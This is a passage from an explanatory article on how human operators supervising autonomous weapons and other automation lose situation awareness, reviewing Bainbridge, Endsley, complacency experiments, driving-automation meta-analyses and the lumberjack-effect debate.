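# Loss of situation awareness when operators take over from autonomous weapons

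## From operating weapons to supervising them

An air-defence system on a warship or beside an airfield can detect an approaching object on radar, classify it, assign an interceptor and launch it, all within seconds. In automatic operation, the operator watches the system do this and has a few seconds to stop a launch that looks wrong.

A supervisor who spends hours watching a machine that is nearly always right ends up with a poor understanding of what is happening in the air and becomes less skilled at doing the job by hand. When the machine makes a mistake, the supervisor may act too late or do the wrong thing.

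### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American forces, defines them as weapons that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further action by an operator. The definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new edition drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

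Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who chooses the target. A missile that steers itself onto a ship an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance, while one that searches a stretch of sea and picks its own ship is autonomous. The operator may also choose a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as an operator's choice. Puscas (2022) draws a similar distinction in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*: software that finds and classifies a target, then shows it to an operator who decides whether to attack, does not by itself make the weapon autonomous.

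The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is operated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks, so the drone could run autonomously but reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous weapon by choice. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

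### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably belongs in this last class and predates most of the debate about such weapons.

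Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have their own names for the two arrangements that keep a person involved.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | If the operator does nothing | Weapon example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Proposes an attack and waits for approval | No attack | The Altius drone, as Just Security describes its reported use |
| Management by exception | Attacks unless the operator stops it in time | The attack goes ahead | Supervised defence of a ship or base against a mass missile attack, a use the Department of Defense provides for |

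If an operator's attention drifts under management by consent, where the weapon fires only with approval, a real attack can get through. Under management by exception, where the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, the same lapse can let a mistaken shot go ahead. Crews of some systems, including the Patriot air-defence missile, can switch between the two arrangements, which changes the kind of error a lapse can cause.

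In supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person oversees it and can adjust, stop or replace it. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study from the office of the service's chief scientist, places supervisory control near the top of a scale from fully manual work to full autonomy. At lower levels, the machine carries out human decisions, gathers information, or ranks options for a person to choose from. According to the study, there may be no time for a person to take part in the decision when a missile is incoming, but there should still be a manual override.

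The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon has the same difficulty. It requires designers to give operators the ability to end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Designers can supply a display and a stop button, but the rules on human judgement depend on whether the operator will understand the display and press the button soon enough.

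In psychology, the "out-of-the-loop problem" is the reduced ability of a person who has been monitoring automation to detect its failure and take over the task. The term does not refer to formal authority, so the problem can affect even a supervisor who is formally "on the loop".

### What the supervisor has to know

The supervisor loses situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* appeared, divides it into three levels, and a single air track (an object the radar is following) illustrates all three.

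- **Level 1, perception.** The track is 40 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second.
- **Level 2, comprehension.** It is a friendly aircraft coming home, or an airliner, or an attacker.
- **Level 3, projection.** In 20 seconds it will be five kilometres nearer if it holds its course, and perhaps inside the range at which it could fire.

Each level depends on the one below it, but an operator can be right at one level and wrong at the next. For example, an operator can read an aircraft's speed and position correctly and still mistake an airliner for an attacker. The decision to stop a launch depends mostly on levels 2 and 3, which an operator may not reach even when all the numbers on the screen are accurate.

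A supervisor also needs this kind of knowledge about the machine, including whether it is getting good data, whether its designers planned for the situation, and what it is about to do. The U.S. Air Force study warns that software and operator can assess the same scene quite differently, since each interprets the data through its own model. The software may classify a track as an incoming missile while the operator thinks it is a returning fighter. The operator usually has no independent view of the scene. Puscas notes that in remotely controlled systems, the operator's whole sensory connection with the machine goes through the interface. If the software has misclassified the track, the symbol on the operator's screen is also wrong.

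### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision goes wrong. The five-page paper concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These amount to watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and nobody chose them as a sensible job for a person.

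Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner, overcorrecting so that the process swings back and forth around its target value. The operator then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the overcorrection. Because a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has less skill and a heavier workload.

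An operator who takes over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators running a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once, such as an air-defence supervisor with only a few seconds, has to rely on minimal information.

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

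A harder problem is that the supervisor cannot check the computer's reasoning as it goes, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster than a person and weighing more factors. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since people whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions have no clear basis for picking out the bad ones.

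The most reliable automation may therefore need the most expensive training. Operators practice taking over whenever a system fails, so if it hardly ever fails, they get almost no practice unless someone pays for simulators.

This argument rests on other people's studies and does not quantify how much performance falls. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

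Applying Bainbridge's work to weapons takes some care. Bainbridge advised shutting a failing process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, the advice was to rely on automatic response whatever the investment, and not to build the process at all if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. Air defence does not fit this advice neatly, and its supervisors are worse placed than plant operators in two respects. Holding fire is simple, but it is not a safe fallback, because the ship may be lost if the track really is a missile. A fast automatic response also helps little when the automation itself has chosen the wrong target.

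### Endsley's restatement for AI

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that all of this applies to software that learns from data, because the person's role stays the same however the machine's behaviour is produced. Endsley had earlier summed up some thirty years of research as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and to be able to take over. On this view, improving the machine makes failures rarer but leaves people worse at handling those that remain.

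Endsley adds five ironies of AI. One is that AI was still not very intelligent, but that judgement was about the systems of early 2023 and quickly became outdated. The other four still apply because they get worse as AI improves.

More intelligent and adaptive systems are harder to understand. Learned behaviour has no readable rules, and a system that keeps learning can gradually stop working the way its operator thinks it does. This particularly undermines a weapon supervisor's level 3 situation awareness, because predicting what will happen next includes predicting what the machine will do.

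People compensate less for a system's weak spots as the system becomes more capable. Someone who feels unsure of the situation ordinarily slows down and looks around, but people mostly do not know when their awareness is poor. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how good people's situation awareness was and how good they thought it was. Endsley also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence, because the Tesla figures are self-reports and do not show how many drivers reported both better awareness and one of these problems.

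As a system becomes more intelligent, its limits and biases also become harder to see, even for its developers, so a supervisor may not know when to distrust it. The more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to believe it, because fluent, confident language hides the usual cues, such as where information came from or whether other data contradict it. Endsley had chatbots in mind for this second point, which would apply to a weapons console only if its software reports in ordinary sentences.

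### Out-of-the-loop loss, automation bias and overload

A supervisor can fail to stop a bad launch for several reasons, and accident reports and policy papers do not always keep them apart.

Out-of-the-loop loss of situation awareness is a failure to notice a change and catch up in time. Suppose an operator is three hours into a quiet watch when the system classifies an airliner as hostile. The operator takes several seconds to register the change, then several more to work out which track it is and where it came from, and by then the interceptor has launched. The operator did not understand the situation well enough to judge whether the classification was right, which is different from being persuaded that it was. Related problems occur in civil aviation, where Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what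 the automation was doing and to work with it correctly.

Automation bias is the acceptance of wrong advice from a machine, and it can affect even an alert operator. In this case, the operator has followed the airliner from the start. The system labels it hostile, and the operator starts from that label, looks for signs that fit, finds that the aircraft is descending, and approves the shot. Endsley describes this as anchoring on the machine's recommendation and then gathering evidence around it. The U.S. Air Force study also reports that a faulty decision aid can make people more likely to err. Management by consent does not protect against this error because the operator gives consent.

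Overload is having more to do than time allows. If forty tracks appear at once and the system proposes a response to each, an operator who knows how to tell an airliner from a missile may still have time to check only a dozen. Automation does not reliably prevent this. According to the Air Force study, automation in aircraft has often reduced pilots' work in cruise, when they had little to do, and increased it during take-off and landing, when they were already busy. Explanations from an AI system can add to the overload because they take time to read.

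The distinction matters because the remedy for each problem worsens the other. Handing more of the forty tracks to the machine relieves overload, but it also makes the operator more of a passive watcher, which is how people end up out of the loop. Requiring approval for every shot keeps the operator busy with the targets, but the overload returns when there are many of them.

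## How passive monitoring weakens situation awareness

Someone who monitors automation can lose situation awareness in several ways and at different levels. An operator who has stopped looking at the radar picture fails at level 1, perception, and misses a new track. An operator who looks steadily can still fail at level 2, comprehension, and not understand what the tracks mean. An alarm can draw the first operator's eyes back to the screen, but it does little for the second.

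### Vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Operators still try to watch, but they notice fewer important events or notice them later. This directly weakens level 1 awareness. It also weakens levels 2 and 3, because operators cannot interpret a change they have not noticed. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour came from experiments on this effect.

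People who supervise a partly automated car in a simulator for 40 minutes get worse at detecting hazards as the drive goes on. They do worse still when researchers make the monitoring harder, for instance by making the location of hazards less predictable, and they report high workload and stress. Boredom alone does not explain that pattern. Watching for rare events may be hard work that drains a limited supply of attention, in which case a supervisor with a crowded screen should tire sooner than one with an empty screen. Automation can also add to the monitoring. Kaber and Endsley pointed out in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that the operator has less to do by hand but often has too many indicators to check.

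Reports from real flights suggest that distraction, as well as fading vigilance, weakens monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from a NASA database of aviation safety reports, covering 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common awareness error, most often because another task had distracted the pilot.

### Complacency

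Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Kaber and Endsley attribute vigilance failures to prolonged monitoring and complacency to too much trust in a machine that usually works, so even a rested operator at the start of a shift can be complacent. Complacency also weakens Level 1 situation awareness, because the operator does not take in what the neglected display is showing.

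The standard experiment on complacency comes from Raja Parasuraman's group. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version, in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. Participants manually kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for faults. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes.

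Some participants used software that caught a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, the software switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers predicted that constant reliability would do more harm, reasoning that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves the same way.

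The results supported this. Participants with variable software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between participants whose software missed two of the sixteen faults and those whose software missed seven. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since people might watch a poor system more closely, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference. When the software stopped catching faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

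*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, who worked through four half-hour sessions. Participants were much worse at detecting the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When they only had to monitor the gauges, however, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. The failures were evidently visible enough, but people missed them when other work competed for their attention. A weapons supervisor who also handles radio traffic and reports to a commander faces similar competing demands.

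The missed faults are less certain evidence of complacency in the strict sense. The experimenters counted detections, not how often participants looked at the gauges, and in the 1992 version they told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. Someone following that instruction would reasonably look at the gauges less. However, participants who caught more faults did just as well on the manual tasks as everyone else, so their better monitoring did not come from neglecting other work. The faults were far more frequent than a deployed weapon's errors are likely to be. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test automation that reliable.

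Other experiments have had mixed results. An earlier study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, used a simulated air traffic control task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to flag a possible conflict between aircraft. Participants were no worse at detecting conflicts with the aid than without it. That fits the 1993 result if monitoring was their only task, as seems likely.

A later study by Prinzel and colleagues, which Gawron reviews, gave 40 students the same mix of monitoring, fuel management and tracking. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency did worse at monitoring, as expected, but also at tracking, which they did by hand. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday slips such as failing to notice signposts. Some of what the questionnaire measures may therefore be general inattentiveness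 rather than trust in machines. Professional experience does not reliably prevent overreliance on automation. In an experiment by Riley, also in Gawron's review, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

### The shift from active to passive processing

An operator may watch the display closely and still lose track of the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with an automobile navigation task that varied how control over route choice was divided between people and an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. The conditions ranged from people choosing unaided to the system choosing alone. In the intermediate conditions, the system only gave advice or worked under something close to management by consent or management by exception.

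The program then failed, and people had to make the choice themselves. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

The loss was in level 2 situation awareness, or comprehension. As *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) summarises the finding, people who only monitor remain aware of low-level information but understand less of what is changing. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive processing more than inattention. If people had stopped watching through fatigue or complacency, they should have missed basic facts as well, but they had noticed those facts without putting them together.

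Kaber and Endsley's account of the passive role helps to explain why monitoring weakens situation awareness. A passive processor scans much the same information as someone in control, but does not plan, choose a response or carry it out. A driver choosing a route has to compare distances, think about traffic and keep the destination in mind, and this work produces understanding. A driver who only checks whether a proposed route looks reasonable can skip most of it. An air-defence operator classifying a track by hand must ask where it came from, what it is transmitting and whether it fits a known flight plan, but may never ask these questions if software supplies the label.

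The evidence for passive processing comes from one laboratory task and depends partly on ruling out other explanations. It shows that keeping operators' eyes on the screen is not enough to maintain situation awareness, but vigilance and complacency may still matter on a six-hour watch, where attention has much longer to drift.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people use phrases like "in the loop", distinguishes a control loop from an information loop and argues that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with the information loop. A supervisor with a working veto is in the control loop but can still be outside the information loop.

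### Measuring awareness by freezing the task

Claims about which level of awareness has fallen depend on how researchers measure it. The most common objective method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators about the situation at that moment, then compare their answers with the simulator's record. In an air-defence simulation, they might ask how far away the nearest track is (level 1), which tracks are friendly (level 2) and which tracks will be within firing range in half a minute (level 3).

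Kaber and Endsley tested 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the researchers froze the task at random to ask questions that measured the student's awareness. In the other two, the automation suddenly failed. Using separate trials stopped the questions from disturbing the recovery from failures, but it also meant that the researchers never measured a student's awareness at the moment of taking over.

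The main alternative is to ask people to rate themselves. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out the most popular scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which ten ratings feed into the formula

SA = U − (D − S)

where U is how well people feel they understand the situation, D is the demand on their attention and S is the attention they have to spare. On this formula, a person can understand the situation equally well in two trials and score lower in the busier one. Since people are also poor judges of their own awareness, SAGAT's factual questions are the better evidence.

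SAGAT's most obvious weakness is that the researcher has to pause the task and intervene, as *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) notes. That is possible in a simulator but not on a busy road or during a missile attack. Because the screens are blank, the questions also test memory, so they can underrate an operator who does not remember a track's height but knows exactly where to find it. Repeated questions may also teach participants what to look at. Finally, each freeze captures a single moment. In a ten-second engagement, an operator who works out the situation after six seconds would fail the questions at second five and pass them at second seven, and those two seconds might determine whether a launch can still be stopped.

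### Lost and altered feedback

People who do a job by hand learn about it partly from the effects of their own actions. A pilot flying manually feels an aircraft pull to one side when an engine weakens. An autopilot can correct the pull so smoothly that the pilot does not feel it.

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. This masked the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The autopilot had removed a level 1 cue, the pull to one side that a pilot flying by hand would have felt.

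Feedback can also fail because the operator depends on a warning that never comes. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit with the flaps and slats wrongly set. The warning system did not work, and they had not checked the settings themselves. The plane crashed, killing all but one of the people on board. Like the green light in Parasuraman's experiments, the warning system's silence could mean either that there was no fault or that the system had missed one.

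In other cases the information is present but easy to misinterpret. Slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot who makes that mistake can read the number correctly but be wrong about what the aircraft will do next, so the failure is at levels 2 and 3.

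Accidents can rarely be traced to a single cause. Gawron's review cites the Strasbourg crash as an example of pilots relying too much on automation. A NASA lecture attributes the 747's plunge to complacency, because the crew had failed to monitor engine thrust. That explanation is compatible with one in which the autopilot masked the problem, since masking a problem also removes one of the cues that would prompt a crew to check the instruments.

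Weapons console software that filters radar returns and merges them into simple symbols makes the display easier to read, but it can also hide a flicker or gap in a track that would have made an experienced operator suspicious.

### Where supervising drivers look

Much of the recent evidence on supervisors' attention comes from cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared driving by hand with supervising the automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

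The table gives their main results in standard deviations, a common scale on which 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | With the automation on | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road and mirrors | Less | 0.62 |
| Looking at the instrument panel | More | 0.66 |
| Looking elsewhere off the road | More | 0.40 |
| Side tasks such as texting, in simulators | More | 0.76 |
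| Side tasks, on real roads | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Mental workload, all measures together | No significant difference | 0.04 |

The shift in gaze is the best supported of these findings. It appears for every area the researchers examined, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. The result for side tasks is weaker, because only three groups of participants produced the large simulator effect and there were signs of publication bias. People may feel freer to pick up a phone in a simulator, where a crash cannot hurt them, but drivers in road tests may also have been more careful because an experimenter usually sat in the car.

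Several driving studies suggest that supervision gets worse with time and familiarity. Miller and Boyle found that glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of a drive with the automation on, but not in manual driving. In a study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, drivers experienced with such systems spent more time looking at a side task than newcomers did. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers with too little to do look for other stimulation to bring their workload back to a comfortable level.

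More freedom to look around is not always harmful. In a simulator study by He and colleagues, drivers supervising automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues that helped them anticipate traffic, which could help level 3 awareness. The effect depends on where drivers direct their spare attention, and much of that detail is lost in an average across 41 studies.

The workload results are harder to interpret. Overall, workload did not differ between supervising the automation and driving manually. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding only when they had a side task in both modes. In reaction-time tests, where drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, they were slightly slower when the automation was on. Slow responses are usually taken as a sign of high workload, but Vasta and Biondi warn that they can also come from having too little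 to do. Some studies found that responses slowed during automated drives, while others found that they sped up.

The gaze result probably applies to weapons better than the workload result does. An operator in a windowless control room has fewer places to look than a driver, but can still turn from the main display to something more engaging. How tiring the supervision is will depend on the number of tracks and the operator's other tasks.

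### Mind wandering and measures of brain activity

Eye tracking can miss mind wandering, in which attention turns to thoughts unrelated to the task while the eyes may stay on the screen. The operator can look straight at a new track without registering it, so level 1 fails even though an eye tracker would show the operator watching. Self-reports, such as those from the Tesla drivers who told researchers that their minds wandered, can also miss it, because people often fail to notice when their thoughts have drifted. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of disengagement in the brain.

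One way to measure spare attention is to play a series of identical sounds with an occasional odd one and record the brain's electrical response. A larger response to the odd sound indicates more spare attention. Two studies in Vasta and Biondi's review found a smaller response when driving automation was on, so drivers had less attention available for the sounds around them. Figalová and colleagues tested 30 drivers on real roads for two hours or more, and Solís-Marcos and colleagues tested 20 in a five-minute simulator drive. If automation simply freed up attention, the response should have been larger. Mind wandering would produce the smaller response, but so would the effort of supervising the car, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

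Recordings of brain rhythms give less consistent results. McDonnell and colleagues found no difference between manual and automated driving among 71 people on real roads. Zhang and colleagues also found no overall difference in a one-hour simulator study with 48 people, but after 40 minutes of automated driving, their participants showed more alpha activity, a rhythm associated with fatigue, and reacted more slowly. Short experiments may end before this disengagement sets in.

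A continuous measure of situation awareness could warn a crew that its supervisor's attention had drifted, which SAGAT cannot do without stopping the task. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith (2025) tries to develop such a measure by estimating awareness from bodily signals, without questioning the operator. Even a good estimate of awareness would not show how well the operator would take over.

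The evidence that disengagement predicts a poor takeover is mostly indirect. Vasta and Biondi argue that drivers who look away will find it harder to keep track of traffic and react to threats, which is plausible. But they excluded studies that dealt only with takeovers, so their results do not show whether the drivers who looked away most were also the slowest to respond. Endsley and Kiris provide more direct evidence, since lower awareness in their experiment was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. However, they measured what people understood, and people can keep their gaze steady and their brains alert without understanding the situation.

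## Whether more automation makes failures harder to recover from

If passive monitoring weakens situation awareness, a machine that does more of the job should leave its supervisor less able to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when the machine fails.

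*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a navigation aid for surgeons. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, or how much of the task the machine does.) A highly automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but an error in it should do more harm than an error in a simpler aid. Similarly, air-defence software that picks targets as well as labelling them may perform better in most engagements but leave the operator less able to step in when it goes wrong.

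### The evidence from 18 experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

"Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation", a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, ranked the conditions within each experiment because degree of automation has no natural unit. It divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it had more authority within a stage, covered a later stage, or both. Software that acts unless someone vetoes it therefore ranks above software that only suggests an action, and manual work ranked zero. The scheme cannot rank a system that fully controls the analysis against one that only suggests actions, but none of the experiments compared the two.

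They then ranked the results of each experiment. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It compares the conditions two at a time and counts the pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher (C) and those in which it scored lower (D). Without ties,

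τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau runs from +1, where every increase in automation raises the score, to −1, where every increase lowers it. In an experiment comparing manual control, light automation and heavy automation, tau is −1 if recovery from a failure gets significantly worse at each step. If manual control and light automation tie and heavy automation is worse, the usual correction for ties gives −0.82. Tau measures how consistently a result changes with automation but not by how much, so recovery that slows by one second at each step and recovery that slows by one minute can both give −1.

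The table shows the average tau for the main outcomes, weighting every experiment equally regardless of size. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation had no effect.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
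| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

Only the first result is strong. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Testing for an effect in either direction would double the p-values to about .06 for recovery and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. The reported p-value for workload is already above that threshold, and the correct value may be higher, because the test statistic printed beside it (t = −1.284) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11.

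Individual experiments also disagree. With more automation, recovery got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it, stayed essentially the same in three and improved in one. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six and rose strongly in two.

Another problem with the awareness figure is that Onnasch and colleagues combined direct measures, such as questions asked during a freeze, with indirect ones, such as whether people followed wrong advice from the machine. On the indirect measures, an operator who has followed the target closely but shows automation bias is scored as having lost awareness.

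### Choosing the target

The meta-analysis also suggests that the danger increases when automation selects actions. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation is that people remember what they have worked out for themselves, so choosing actions keeps them familiar with the situation, and they lose that benefit when the machine chooses instead.

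An air-defence console can fall on either side of this boundary. One merges radar returns into tracks and labels each as friendly, unknown or hostile, and the operator decides which to engage. Another also picks the tracks to shoot down and assigns an interceptor to each, and the operator approves or vetoes its choices. The first console's operator has to compare the tracks to work out which is most urgent. If the second console's automation shuts down halfway through a raid, its operator has to start that comparison from scratch.

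The −.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In these figures, recovery also means doing the task by hand after the automation has broken down completely. A console that labels an airliner hostile has not broken down, and an operator who still chooses the targets will be relying on a wrong label. The boundary is therefore a better guide to what happens when a weapon's software stops than when it misidentifies something.

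*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division of work with a weapon. In the partly automated condition, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and they tracked more accurately with either form of automation than by hand. The paper recommends leaving the final release to the pilot because performance was better, which is separate from the moral argument for doing so. Faster monitoring should help an operator notice a fault, but the operator would still have to recover from it.

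### Intermediate levels of automation

If full automation leaves people unprepared and manual work is too slow, something in between might be best. Endsley and Kiris's route-planning experiment suggested this. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested the idea in more detail, probably in the same box-clearing experiment that Kaber and Endsley reported elsewhere. They split the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and gave each part to the person, the computer or both.

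During normal operation, automation helped people most when the computer carried out the chosen action. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. Performance was also significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

Letting the computer select the option reduced workload and increased situation awareness, though it improved performance only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which places the added risk at the point where the computer takes over selection. On a weapons console, Endsley and Kaber's results would support having the operator still launch the interceptor by hand, while the meta-analysis would support having the operator still choose the target. The experiment also shows that a single ranking can hide opposing effects. Onnasch and colleagues coded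 workload in the experiment as rising strongly with automation, even though it fell when the computer selected the option.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no middle level of automation avoids the trade-off, because each increase seems to add some risk. Where recovery matters, they advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

Calhoun and colleagues (2009) found that high automation can also slow operators down. In their experiment, described in Ruff and Calhoun's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), participants supervised one or three simulated uncrewed aircraft and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high, because they spent time checking a routing aid that they could not fully rely on. This is the only experiment in the meta-analysis in which routine performance got worse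 with more automation.

These participants were not complacent about the automation, but checking it took them time. A planner rerouting a surveillance drone usually has that time. An air-defence operator who checks each proposed launch as carefully may not finish before the interceptor has launched. The experiment had only six participants, though, so it gives a poor estimate of how long the delay would be.

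In later experiments in the same programme, participants assigned new tasks to the aircraft and then rerouted them. They completed both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload also favoured similar levels, and Ruff and Calhoun saw signs that people in the mixed conditions had lost track of what the automation was set to do. A weapons crew that lets software assign interceptors but approves each launch by hand could lose track in the same way, especially if the settings change during a watch.

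### The nuclear control-room experiment

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would carry over to professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they asked why design guidance relied so heavily on a model with questionable predictive value.

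Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested whether more automation makes failures harder to recover from. Their study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used a full nuclear power plant simulator and licensed operating crews. Eight three-person crews worked under four conditions, in which a computerised procedure system did none, some or most of the work of stepping through a test of the plant's pressure relief system.

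The test took about half an hour and opened and closed 16 pilot valves. One of them failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut a second valve to block it. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief system, and the reactor later shut down automatically. Both times, the crew had to deal quickly with the stuck valve again to prevent a rapid loss of coolant.

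More automation did not make crews significantly slower or worse at handling the fault, and it did not change their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, and gave five reasons.

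- **The wrong thing failed.** The valve broke, but the procedure system did not. An aid that keeps working may well help people manage a fault elsewhere, and more of it may help more. A proper test would have had the procedure system stop or recommend a wrong step.
- **The awareness measure missed the point.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
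- **The operators felt the effect.** Their own ratings showed significantly more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given this little weight.
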